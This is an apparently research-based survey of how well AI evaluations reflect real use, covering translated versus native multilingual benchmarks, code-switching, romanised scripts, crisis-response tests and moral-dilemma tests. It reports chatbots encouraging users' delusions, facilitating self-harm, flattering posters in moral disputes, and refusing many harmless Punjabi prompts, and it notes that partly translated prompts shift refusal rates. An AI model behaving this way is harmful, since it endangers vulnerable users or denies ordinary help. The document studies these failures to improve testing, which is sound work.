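Translated phrasing can also sound foreign. To avoid this, *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) had German and Spanish speakers memorise a task and then describe it in their own words. *MEDAL* (2025) compares dialogues that models wrote directly in a language with dialogues translated from English. A model acting as judge rated the direct ones more natural in most languages, though Spanish translations were often about as good. But a machine wrote both kinds, so the comparison doesn't show how people write.

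Even a perfect translation keeps the original subject matter. A question about US accounting rules is still about US accounting rules when translated into Tagalog. Singh and colleagues had reviewers examine 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. In the humanities, 68% of questions needed such knowledge, compared with about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

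### The same models on translated and native tests

Native tests are ones that people write in the language itself. They include local exams, quizzes and real posts such as the Korean picture questions described earlier. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models both translated MMLU questions and native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

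| Native test | Content | Kendall's tau | Top five models in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and medical licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 | 4 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 3 |
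| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | 3 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that the two tests put in opposite orders is

(1 − tau) / 2

The 29 models form 406 pairs. The Swedish exams and translated MMLU therefore rank roughly 22 of these pairs differently, while SwedishFacts and translated MMLU rank 99 differently.

High agreement is partly to be expected, because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and a very large model will beat a tiny one on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether adding the translated score to a model's size and reading score improved predictions of its native score. It clearly did for four of the seven native tests, including the Norwegian quiz, but the evidence was weaker for the Danish test and the Estonian version of INCLUDE.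 There was no significant improvement for SwedishFacts, the only test without multiple-choice answers, and this difference in format may explain some of the disagreement.

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, also found that translated questions work better for comparing models than for judging a model in one language. They had native speakers write 500 questions on local topics in each of 31 languages, and had the English set translated into the other 30. Switching from native to translated questions didn't change the ranking of 11 models, but it changed a model's score in a single language by up to 22 points, which is large given that the best model averaged only 34%. GPT-4o's gaps ranged from 22 points in one direction to 14 in the other, and almost cancelled out on average. A company could probably use the translated questions to choose between two models, but not to decide whether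 a model's Bengali is good enough.

Machine translation added a further error. Every model's average score was 2% to 34% lower on machine translations than on human translations, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares test scores with users' votes for the answers they prefer on Chatbot Arena. Scores on a knowledge test originally written in Chinese had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two Chinese translations of MMLU.

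Tests with questions originally written in the target language don't always track user ratings better than translated tests. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge compared six strong open models in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) and found that neither INCLUDE, which uses native questions, nor a translated mathematics test tracked Arena ratings. The correlations were −0.26 and −0.09, both too small to distinguish from zero with six models. When they examined one model's mistakes, most came from faulty reasoning or missing facts, and few from misreading the question. A multiple-choice exam in Bengali also doesn't test whether a model can write good Bengali, even if the questions were originally written in Bengali.

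Their alternative is to have a model translate a passage from English into another language and back, then check whether the meaning stayed the same. Scores on this test correlated with the ratings at 0.94.

### The case for translating

Translated tests have one advantage over native tests, which is that they ask the same questions in every language. If a model scores 80% on a set of questions in French and 60% on the same questions in Swahili, the subject matter can't explain the gap, although a poor translation might. INCLUDE doesn't allow this comparison. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that its German questions include some about driving licences, while its French questions cover other topics.

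*MultiLoKo* shows that native scores can be misleading. Tagalog had the second-highest average of all 31 languages, ahead of many languages with far more training text. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were easier.

Translation also helped separate hard questions from models' weak language skills. The Bengali questions ranked 26th by average score in Bengali but fourth in English translation, so the questions themselves were probably not the main difficulty. Translating questions originally written in each language keeps the local subject matter and still allows a comparison between languages.

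Other researchers keep languages comparable by removing local content. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, leaves out every question that GPT-4o flagged as culturally sensitive. Human experts flagged far fewer, so the filter probably removed many usable questions. Removing local content also makes the test less like real use, since people often ask about where they live.

### Mixing languages

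How often people code-switch depends heavily on who they are. In online speech, *CS-YODAS* (2026) identifies switching in 6.87% of Hindi segments but 0.01% of Russian ones. About 70% of the switches its method detects are real.

People may also switch languages differently with a chatbot. For *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole. Each student had two five-minute chats. They mostly used English, and they often changed language between messages but rarely within one. When the topic moved from university to local food and culture, the share of messages in Spanish or the Creole rose from 15% to 24%. A test set about academic subjects would therefore miss some of the switching, even if these same students wrote it.

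Real users sometimes mix languages, so the model has to decide which one to answer in. This problem doesn't arise in most benchmarks. *OLA* (2026) examines 335 WildChat conversations that mix Korean and English. Users state the language they want in only 45 of them, many of which are translation requests. In the other 290, the model has to infer it from context.

Researchers often generate mixed-language text because natural examples are hard to collect. *IndicTalk* (2026) turns about 142,000 news articles and blog posts into 1.3 million conversations that mix Indian languages with other languages. The native-script versions have an average mixing score of about 38, on a scale where text split evenly between two languages scores 50. They mix languages much more than the students' messages do, although people in India may well mix more than people in Curaçao.

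Artificial mixing can also break rules that bilingual speakers follow without thinking. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) gives the example "la fork", which puts a feminine Spanish article before a word whose Spanish equivalent is masculine. People who worked on a map task with a chatbot that wrote like this enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

Models are moderately less accurate when questions mix languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), performance on mixed questions fell by about 11% on average across 16 language pairs. Losses were smaller when the mixing was denser. Native speakers found mixed text more natural when it kept the grammar of the non-English language, but models performed better when the grammar was English. An artificial test with dense mixing and English grammar would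 therefore probably understate the loss on natural messages.

The effect on refusals varies more. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment with partly translated prompts on four models. Changing how the languages were arranged shifted the refusal rate by 0.5 to 13.7 points when the second language was Spanish, and by at most 5.3 points when it was Chinese. The experiment found no clear effect for harmless prompts, but the sample was small.

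### Typing in Latin letters

Many people romanise languages such as Hindi, which means they type them in Latin letters. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers sent to a health charity in India. Users had romanised 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones, but fewer than half the Kannada and Marathi ones.

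Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort 3,153 messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to decide. The averages for four of the strongest models were:

| Correct label → model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency → emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency → non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency → too little information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
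| Non-emergency → non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency → too little information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised emergencies about equally often in both scripts. The main difference was that they more often labelled romanised messages as unclear. One user asked, "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", meaning what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o labelled this too vague, but it classified a similar question in Marathi script correctly. If the service responds by asking for details, the mistake delays the answer. Telling someone with an emergency not to worry is more dangerous, and that happened less often with romanised messages.

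People who romanise might also describe different problems. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o write the same 453 health prompts in both scripts. Scores on the romanised version were still 5.4 points lower on average, so the script causes some of the loss. But an automatic conversion may be more regular than real typing. One phrase can have several romanised spellings, depending on the writer's habits, pronunciation and typing speed (*Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali*, 2025).

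Converting the messages back to native script can help if the conversion is accurate. When GPT-4o converted the real messages, Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, close to the 78.2 it scored on messages that users had typed in native script. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tests seven models on Bangla dialects. Its rule-based converter got 14% to 21% of characters wrong and recovered none of the performance lost to romanisation. Gemini scored 62.1 on the original script, 57.8 on romanised text and 55.6 after conversion.

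### Whether safety behaviour carries over

A model that does well on safety tests in English may do worse in other languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in languages with a moderate amount and 43.9% in languages with little. In most of the languages where the models refused less often, their internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests. This suggests that the models often detect the harm but don't refuse.

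The gap was smaller in a joint test by government bodies from several countries and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with people checking the replies. Results in other languages stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English ones, and both models handled privacy requests more safely in some other languages than in English. The models are old, though, and most languages had only one test run.

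The testers also compared human judgments with a model's. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, often because a reply began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. Errors that large in automatic judging could hide a real difference between two languages or produce a false one.

Newer results vary by model and type of request. *PowerBench* (2026) tests 22 models on requests that would shift power, and finds that they refuse requests in Chinese about as often as the average across eight languages. It also cites Marx and Dunaiski (2026), who found that language significantly affected harmful output in multi-turn conversations but not in single requests. If that holds more widely, tests that translate single prompts could miss most of language's effect on harmful output. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026)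 covers ten models that could use a tool. Gemma 4 31B gave harmful answers without calling the tool to between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests, depending on the language, while Qwen 3.5 27B gave no such answers in any of the seven languages.

A low rate of harmful answers isn't always a sign of safety. Some of the smaller models in that study gave harmless replies because they couldn't understand the request or answer in its language. Testers can catch this by also checking whether the model gives useful answers to ordinary requests. Models may refuse those too, as an older Mistral model did with 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts in *IndicSafe* (2026).

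Translated safety prompts can also stop testing what they were meant to test. One prompt in the joint exercise came from a Japanese dataset, and its Telugu version asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. One model replied in mixed-up Telugu and English that he had become a film star. Reviewers in Canada judged the Cantonese replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants there. They found that some prompts meant to describe misuse no longer did.

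## Do crisis tests resemble the way distressed people write?

Mostly they don't. The usual crisis test gives a model a single message containing a direct question about suicide or a plain statement of suicidal thoughts, then checks whether the reply refuses or recommends help. People in real distress are often less direct. They may hint at what they mean, reveal it over many messages or mention it while asking for something else, as in this invented message:

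> can you make this sound less sad, its to my sister about taking the cat. she can have the rest of my stuff too i wont need it after sunday

A user might ask a model to edit a letter that could mean they are moving abroad or planning to die. A good reply would gently ask what they mean. A model could pass every test that mentions suicide outright and still edit this letter without asking.

### What people write in real conversations

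Real disclosures can be hard to recognise, even for a system built to find them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, who invented a code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. Later the user used only the code. The separate program that scans Ash's conversations for risk missed these messages because they never mentioned self-harm explicitly, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

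In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot had often encouraged. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages, and two researchers checked every message it had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. Delusional thinking was far more common, appearing in 15.5% of the users' messages.

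Moore and colleagues probably undercounted suicidal messages, because they set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms and, as they warn, their tool can miss euphemisms. Indirect disclosures are the most likely to be missed, so even a study of real logs can make disclosure look more explicit than it is.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These rates come from people who had already come to harm, mostly while using GPT-4o, so we can't apply them to ChatGPT users in general.

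The median conversation in these logs had 14 messages, but the mean was 82. The shorter half of the conversations therefore contained at most 9% of the messages. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026), multi-turn tests often stop after about five turns, whereas harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. The paper, whose authors include several psychiatrists, adds that people can lose sleep, withdraw from friends or otherwise get worse even if the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

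### How common these conversations are

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025:

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

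The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies these rates to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million in February. If the rate for suicidal planning or intent hadn't changed, it would then have applied to about 1.35 million people.

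OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. Rates this low also depend heavily on definitions. The 69 confirmed suicidal messages in the delusional-spiral logs are only about 0.03% of what those users wrote, which is less than OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT as a whole. The two teams counted different things, so the lower rate is not evidence that people in a severe crisis were less suicidal than the average user.

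False alarms are also a problem because real cases are rare. In one check by Stamatis and colleagues, a model that looked for risk wrongly flagged 5 of 594 conversations that contained none. Suppose a detector had the same false-alarm rate on 100,000 messages, 50 of which showed signs of suicidal thoughts. It would raise about 840 false alarms, so even if it caught all 50 real cases, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

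The mix of conversations is different on Ash, a product for people seeking mental-health support. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of 600 random Ash conversations, or 1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

### Four test sets and 20,000 conversations

Stamatis and colleagues are unusual in having studied the same chatbot with published tests and in real use. They first ran Ash's model and six general-purpose models on four test sets, repeating the prompts many times. GPT-5.1 is shown for comparison:

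| Test set | What it measures | Ash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions related to suicide | Direct answers | 11.3% | 67.6% |
| 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | Harmful replies | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| The same 30 prompts, with an innocent reason added | Harmful replies | 12.3% | 68.7% |
| Plainly unsafe requests | Appropriate replies | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Conversations that reframe an unsafe request | Safe replies | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

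How safe Ash looks depends greatly on the test. It gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time when given the self-harm prompts on their own, but 10.0% of the time when the user added an innocent reason for asking. It scored almost perfectly on the last two sets, but these no longer distinguish between the models.

A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful. Asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good online resources, Ash answered directly only 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this reluctance could reflect careful judgment or indiscriminate avoidance.

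They then audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm without intent to die. It flagged 800 conversations, using looser rules for September than for December. Ash's risk classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of these 80 conversations and failed to do so in three.

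All three involved self-injury rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" near the end. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't give a helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, though it had provided them a week earlier and did so again three days later. The user said afterwards that the urge had gone. That conversation may have helped, but it counts as a failure because the audit measures whether Ash provided resources.

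The failure rate depends on what the three cases are divided by:

| Conversations counted | Number | Share with no crisis resources |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the language model | 800 | 0.38% |
| Missed by the classifier and confirmed by clinicians | 80 | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the rate of 3 in 800, but neither that rate nor the 3.75% is the chance that a person at risk gets no help. The 800 conversations include 264 in which clinicians had found no risk and 456 that the classifier caught and clinicians hadn't reviewed. The 3.75% (3 of the remaining 80) leaves out everyone the classifier caught.

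These rates can't be compared with the 6.2% or 10.0% from the tests. The second test set measures harmful replies, while the audit measures missing crisis resources, and a reply can contain both a helpline number and harmful advice. The test rates are shares of replies to deliberately risky prompts, whereas most real conversations involve no such risk. The tests also used Ash's model alone, while users also had the classifier, which can display a safety banner, and closer monitoring after an alarm. A fair comparison would run the test prompts through the whole product, or the real messages through the model alone, and score both sets of replies the same way.

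To look for cases that the automated search had missed, clinicians also read the 600 random conversations without knowing what had been flagged. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations with confirmed risk. From zero failures in 600, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain an unhandled risk. But only 1% of the conversations contained any risk, so a rate of 0.5% would mean failing about half the people who needed help. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 46% among those people.

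Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded a fifth author's research. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't recheck them, and users who agreed to share their data may differ from those who didn't. The other models were evaluated only on the test sets, so the audit doesn't show whether Ash is safer than ChatGPT in real use.

### Making scripted tests more realistic

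Many newer tests have a user simulator play the distressed person over several turns. VERA-MH, an open test from the mental-health company Spring Health, varies how openly this person talks about suicide. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 90 VERA-MH conversations and rate the level of disclosure as low, moderate or high. Only 36.5% of the 178 ratings matched the intended level.

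That is barely better than chance, since random guesses among three equally common levels would match a third of the time. Most mismatches were off by one level. Clinicians' ratings of the simulated users' suicide risk matched the intended level more often, in 71.6% of cases, and the ratings that didn't match were nearly always lower than the designers had intended. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' way of communicating 2.9 out of 5 on average, and some complained of repetition.

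This matters most for low disclosure, which Bentley and colleagues consider the hardest case for a chatbot. If a simulated user who is meant to drop hints speaks openly instead, the chatbot gets credit for picking up a hint when none was given. Bentley and colleagues, all Spring Health employees, have since given the simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to reduce repetition. Safety ratings generated by a model agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, so the main weakness was in the simulated users rather than the scoring.

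In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 doctors rated simulated messages for realism, seeing each one with only the chatbot's reply. Raters can spot stilted wording this way, but they can't judge whether a crisis develops at a believable pace over a whole conversation.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is a test that changes one part of a teenager's behaviour at a time. It starts with 106 scenarios written by clinicians, some of them based on real cases. When the chatbot asks about something the teenager hasn't revealed, for example, the program copies the conversation and continues each copy differently. The teenager may answer plainly, share a little, hint or deny it. Other branches vary whether the teenager accepts help and how they react when the chatbot refuses a request. Everything before the split is identical, as in a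 pair of vignettes that differ in one detail.

The test covered 18 models in 32,555 conversations, with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to put safety first. The system prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the rate of failure to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Without the system prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the user pushed back against a refusal.

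These rates reflect a strict standard, since a chatbot can fail by responding too late as well as by giving harmful help. They also come from simulated teenagers. Mock and colleagues chose the simulator after clinicians rated it "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that real teenagers would write the same things.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, kept a fixed script but extended it past the usual stopping point. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots. Each opened with the user explicitly disclosing suicidal thoughts. The user then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, before changing the subject to medieval history.

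In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, so a test that ended there would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots. The average number of refusals a chatbot withstood before it stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

But persistence isn't the same as good care. Nearly every reply from the Claude models during the refusals included a question about the user's safety, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies rarely did once the subject had changed. Of the replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time, whereas a real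 person might explain, hesitate or relent.

Those conversations ran through APIs without a system prompt. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public products instead, using personas suited to Singapore's languages, including the local variety of English. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, half with a user who had suicidal thoughts but no specific plan and half with one who was planning suicide. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general-purpose chatbots.

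Claude Sonnet 5 averaged only 1.4 harmful behaviours, yet 46.7% of its conversations contained at least one. Reporting only that it behaved harmfully in nearly half of crisis conversations would be accurate but would hide most of the difference between it and the companion apps. Six experts reviewed the definitions of these behaviours but didn't check the labels a model gave the conversations, so the counts are less certain than the definitions.

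### How tests can mislead in both directions

Explicit tests probably overstate how well models detect risk. Nearly every chatbot responded to the plain statements in the refusal study, while about half of the responses to indirect risk in SAFE-Teen failed. The studies used different criteria and models, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of indirectness alone. But the share of disclosures that are explicit could matter a lot. If a model recognised 99% of explicit disclosures and 50% of indirect ones, and three in ten disclosures were explicit, it would recognise about 65% overall. OpenAI's message figure doesn't show the real share because it combines explicit and implicit signs.

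Tests full of extreme requests can instead overstate harm. GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies to 52% of the prompts in the second test set, but most distressed users probably ask for something else, so that figure doesn't measure how often it harms them. OpenAI says that it chooses its crisis tests for their difficulty and that the error rates don't represent normal traffic.

Such tests can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI compared an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the previous version on its hard test conversations, and separately estimated the improvement in real traffic:

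| Area | Undesired replies in tests, before and after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests nearly matched the improvement in real traffic for suicide and self-harm but overestimated it in the other two areas. The close match may be partly luck, because the traffic figure also includes the effect of other new safeguards. For real traffic, OpenAI published only the reductions in bad replies, not the failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how many such replies remain.

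Using real messages doesn't automatically fix these problems. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. It gives the model being tested up to 20 messages from a real conversation and has it write the next reply. The researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. Behaviours such as endorsing a delusion appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, but in only 50.3% of the new replies when GPT-4o answered the same messages again.

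Much of this drop is probably a selection effect. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so the worst passages tend to include replies that were worse than the model's usual ones. Moore and colleagues had expected the drop for this reason. Part of a new model's apparent improvement over the original chatbot may therefore come from how the researchers chose the passages.

Although selecting bad passages can make the test overstate harm, cutting them short can make models look too safe. When Moore and colleagues restored 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have that much history, and the people in them may differ from other users. But delusional replies also became more common with longer histories after the researchers accounted for the chatbot's earlier behaviour.

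Scoring is also uncertain, because people can find these replies hard to judge. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots' replies to delusional users, one rater first thought that ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion, but after a closer reading decided that it was repeating itself in elaborate language. Another rater found a reply that both redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

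Some risk never appears in the text. Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while someone whose messages sound alarming may be in no danger. They propose asking patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, linking these to health records. Researchers could then see which conversations came before a hospital admission or self-harm, including those in which nobody mentioned suicide.

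## Do answers to moral test cases predict advice on real dilemmas?

Answers to moral test cases only loosely predict the advice a model gives on real dilemmas. When researchers put the same dilemma to a model twice, once for a verdict and once for free-form advice, the two answers often conflict. Test cases can still show which features of a situation affect a model's judgment.

### One dilemma in two forms

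The best-known moral test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Vignettes like this fix the outcomes, offer two options, usually involve strangers and demand a verdict. An everyday dilemma can take the same form, as in this invented example:

> Ana knows that her brother has lost his job and is hiding it from his wife. On Thursday the couple will sign for a mortgage they can't afford. If Ana tells the wife, the couple will keep their savings, but her brother will never speak to Ana again. Should Ana tell her? Answer only "yes" or "no".

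A real request might look more like this one, also invented:

> my brother got let go in march and hes still leaving the house every morning like normal. his wife just sent me pics of the new place shes so happy. i promised him i wouldnt say anything and he says hes got something lined up?? what do i even reply to her

The second writer doesn't know whether the brother will have a job in time, and the model gets only one side of the story. The writer asked for help with a text message, but may also want to hear that keeping the promise was right. A good reply might draft a neutral text and suggest giving the brother a few days to tell his wife himself, which the vignette doesn't allow. A model that answers "yes" to the vignette might still write a cheerful text about the new house.

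Researchers sometimes have to press models to choose an action. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models at first declined to endorse one in its dilemmas. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), by contrast, models could choose to allocate a kidney by flipping a coin, but they seldom did, and they expressed indecision far less often than people did.

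### Trolley problems and their wording

The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. Researchers later gave models the same kind of case, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come steadily closer to human preferences. This is little evidence of how models advise people on real dilemmas, since users rarely ask chatbots about such cases.

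Other studies change the victims or the language. The vignettes in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) put a best friend, five lobsters or five sentient robots in the trolley's path. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) cites work on trolley problems in several languages. Translated tests like these let researchers compare results between languages, but they don't show which dilemmas people bring up in each one.

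The newest replication shows how much the wording matters. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported in 2025 that a model trained to reason before answering was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their test on four OpenAI models with several versions of the prompt. The original version only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge. These are some of the shares of answers that endorsed the sacrifice:

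| Model and dilemma | Original prompt | Scenario described in full | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| o3-mini, trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 71% | 53% |

On the original trolley prompt, 69% of GPT-4o's replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich says the request for advice, "Should I…?", triggered safety refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the opening of the prompt to describe the scenario also removed the refusals. The results also depended on the date, since nine days earlier the same version of GPT-4o had endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of its answers to the original prompt.

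### Everyday dilemmas with two options

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) moved the subject matter closer to ordinary life in *DailyDilemmas*. They used a language model to generate 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the values each action serves. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. Models' choices favoured care over loyalty, and self-expression over survival.

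In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) checked whether such preferences also appear in longer answers to the same dilemmas. They tested small open models from five families. Each model chose an action, then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that came up earlier counted as stronger preferences.

The preferences in the short and long answers correlated only weakly. Even among long answers, the preferences in those with 5 arguments matched poorly with the preferences in those with 10 or 20. Some of this is probably noise, since one model's preferences also varied when it wrote the same kind of answer repeatedly. The long format is also artificial, as people don't normally ask for 20 arguments in order of preference.

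*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) argues that invented dilemmas may miss the trade-offs people face, so it takes its cases from Reddit. But it still infers its three models' values from the choices they make, so it changes the source of the dilemmas more than the models' task.

### The same post, judged and answered

The Reddit forum Am I the Asshole (AITA), which supplied the paired stories in the comparison of chatbots and APIs, allows a more direct test. Researchers can give a model the same post with and without an instruction to judge it. The posts describe real disputes, but they differ somewhat from chatbot prompts because people wrote them for strangers and asked for a verdict.

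van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one condition, the model had to assign blame and then explain its verdict. In another, it received only the post and replied freely, and a second model worked out whom the reply blamed. The writer was solely at fault in 38.2% of the forced verdicts but only 9.2% of the free replies. About 21% of the free replies gave no verdict.

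Withheld verdicts can't explain the whole 29-point drop. Even if every one replaced a verdict against the writer, about 8 points of the drop must have come from replies that gave a different verdict, such as blaming the other person or nobody. On unedited posts, the free reply implied a different verdict from the forced one 55% of the time, whereas repeating the forced version unchanged altered about 8% of verdicts.

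The researchers chose posts to balance the possible verdicts, so 38.2% isn't the rate at which models blame ordinary posters. Free-form replies are also hard to score consistently. Two people who sorted 100 of them into the five possible verdicts agreed 66.1% of the time, and 88.7% of the time when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the poster at all.

An earlier study seems to contradict this result. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and measured how often the models cleared them:

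| Model | One-word verdict | Free reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 38% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 34% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 26% |
| Average | 44% | 40% |

Here the free replies were slightly harsher on average. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues counted a free reply as blaming the writer if it acknowledged any wrongdoing, even in passing, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva had separate categories for shared blame and for replies with no verdict. A reply that said "you could have handled that more gently, but she overreacted" might count as blaming the writer in the first study but not in the second.

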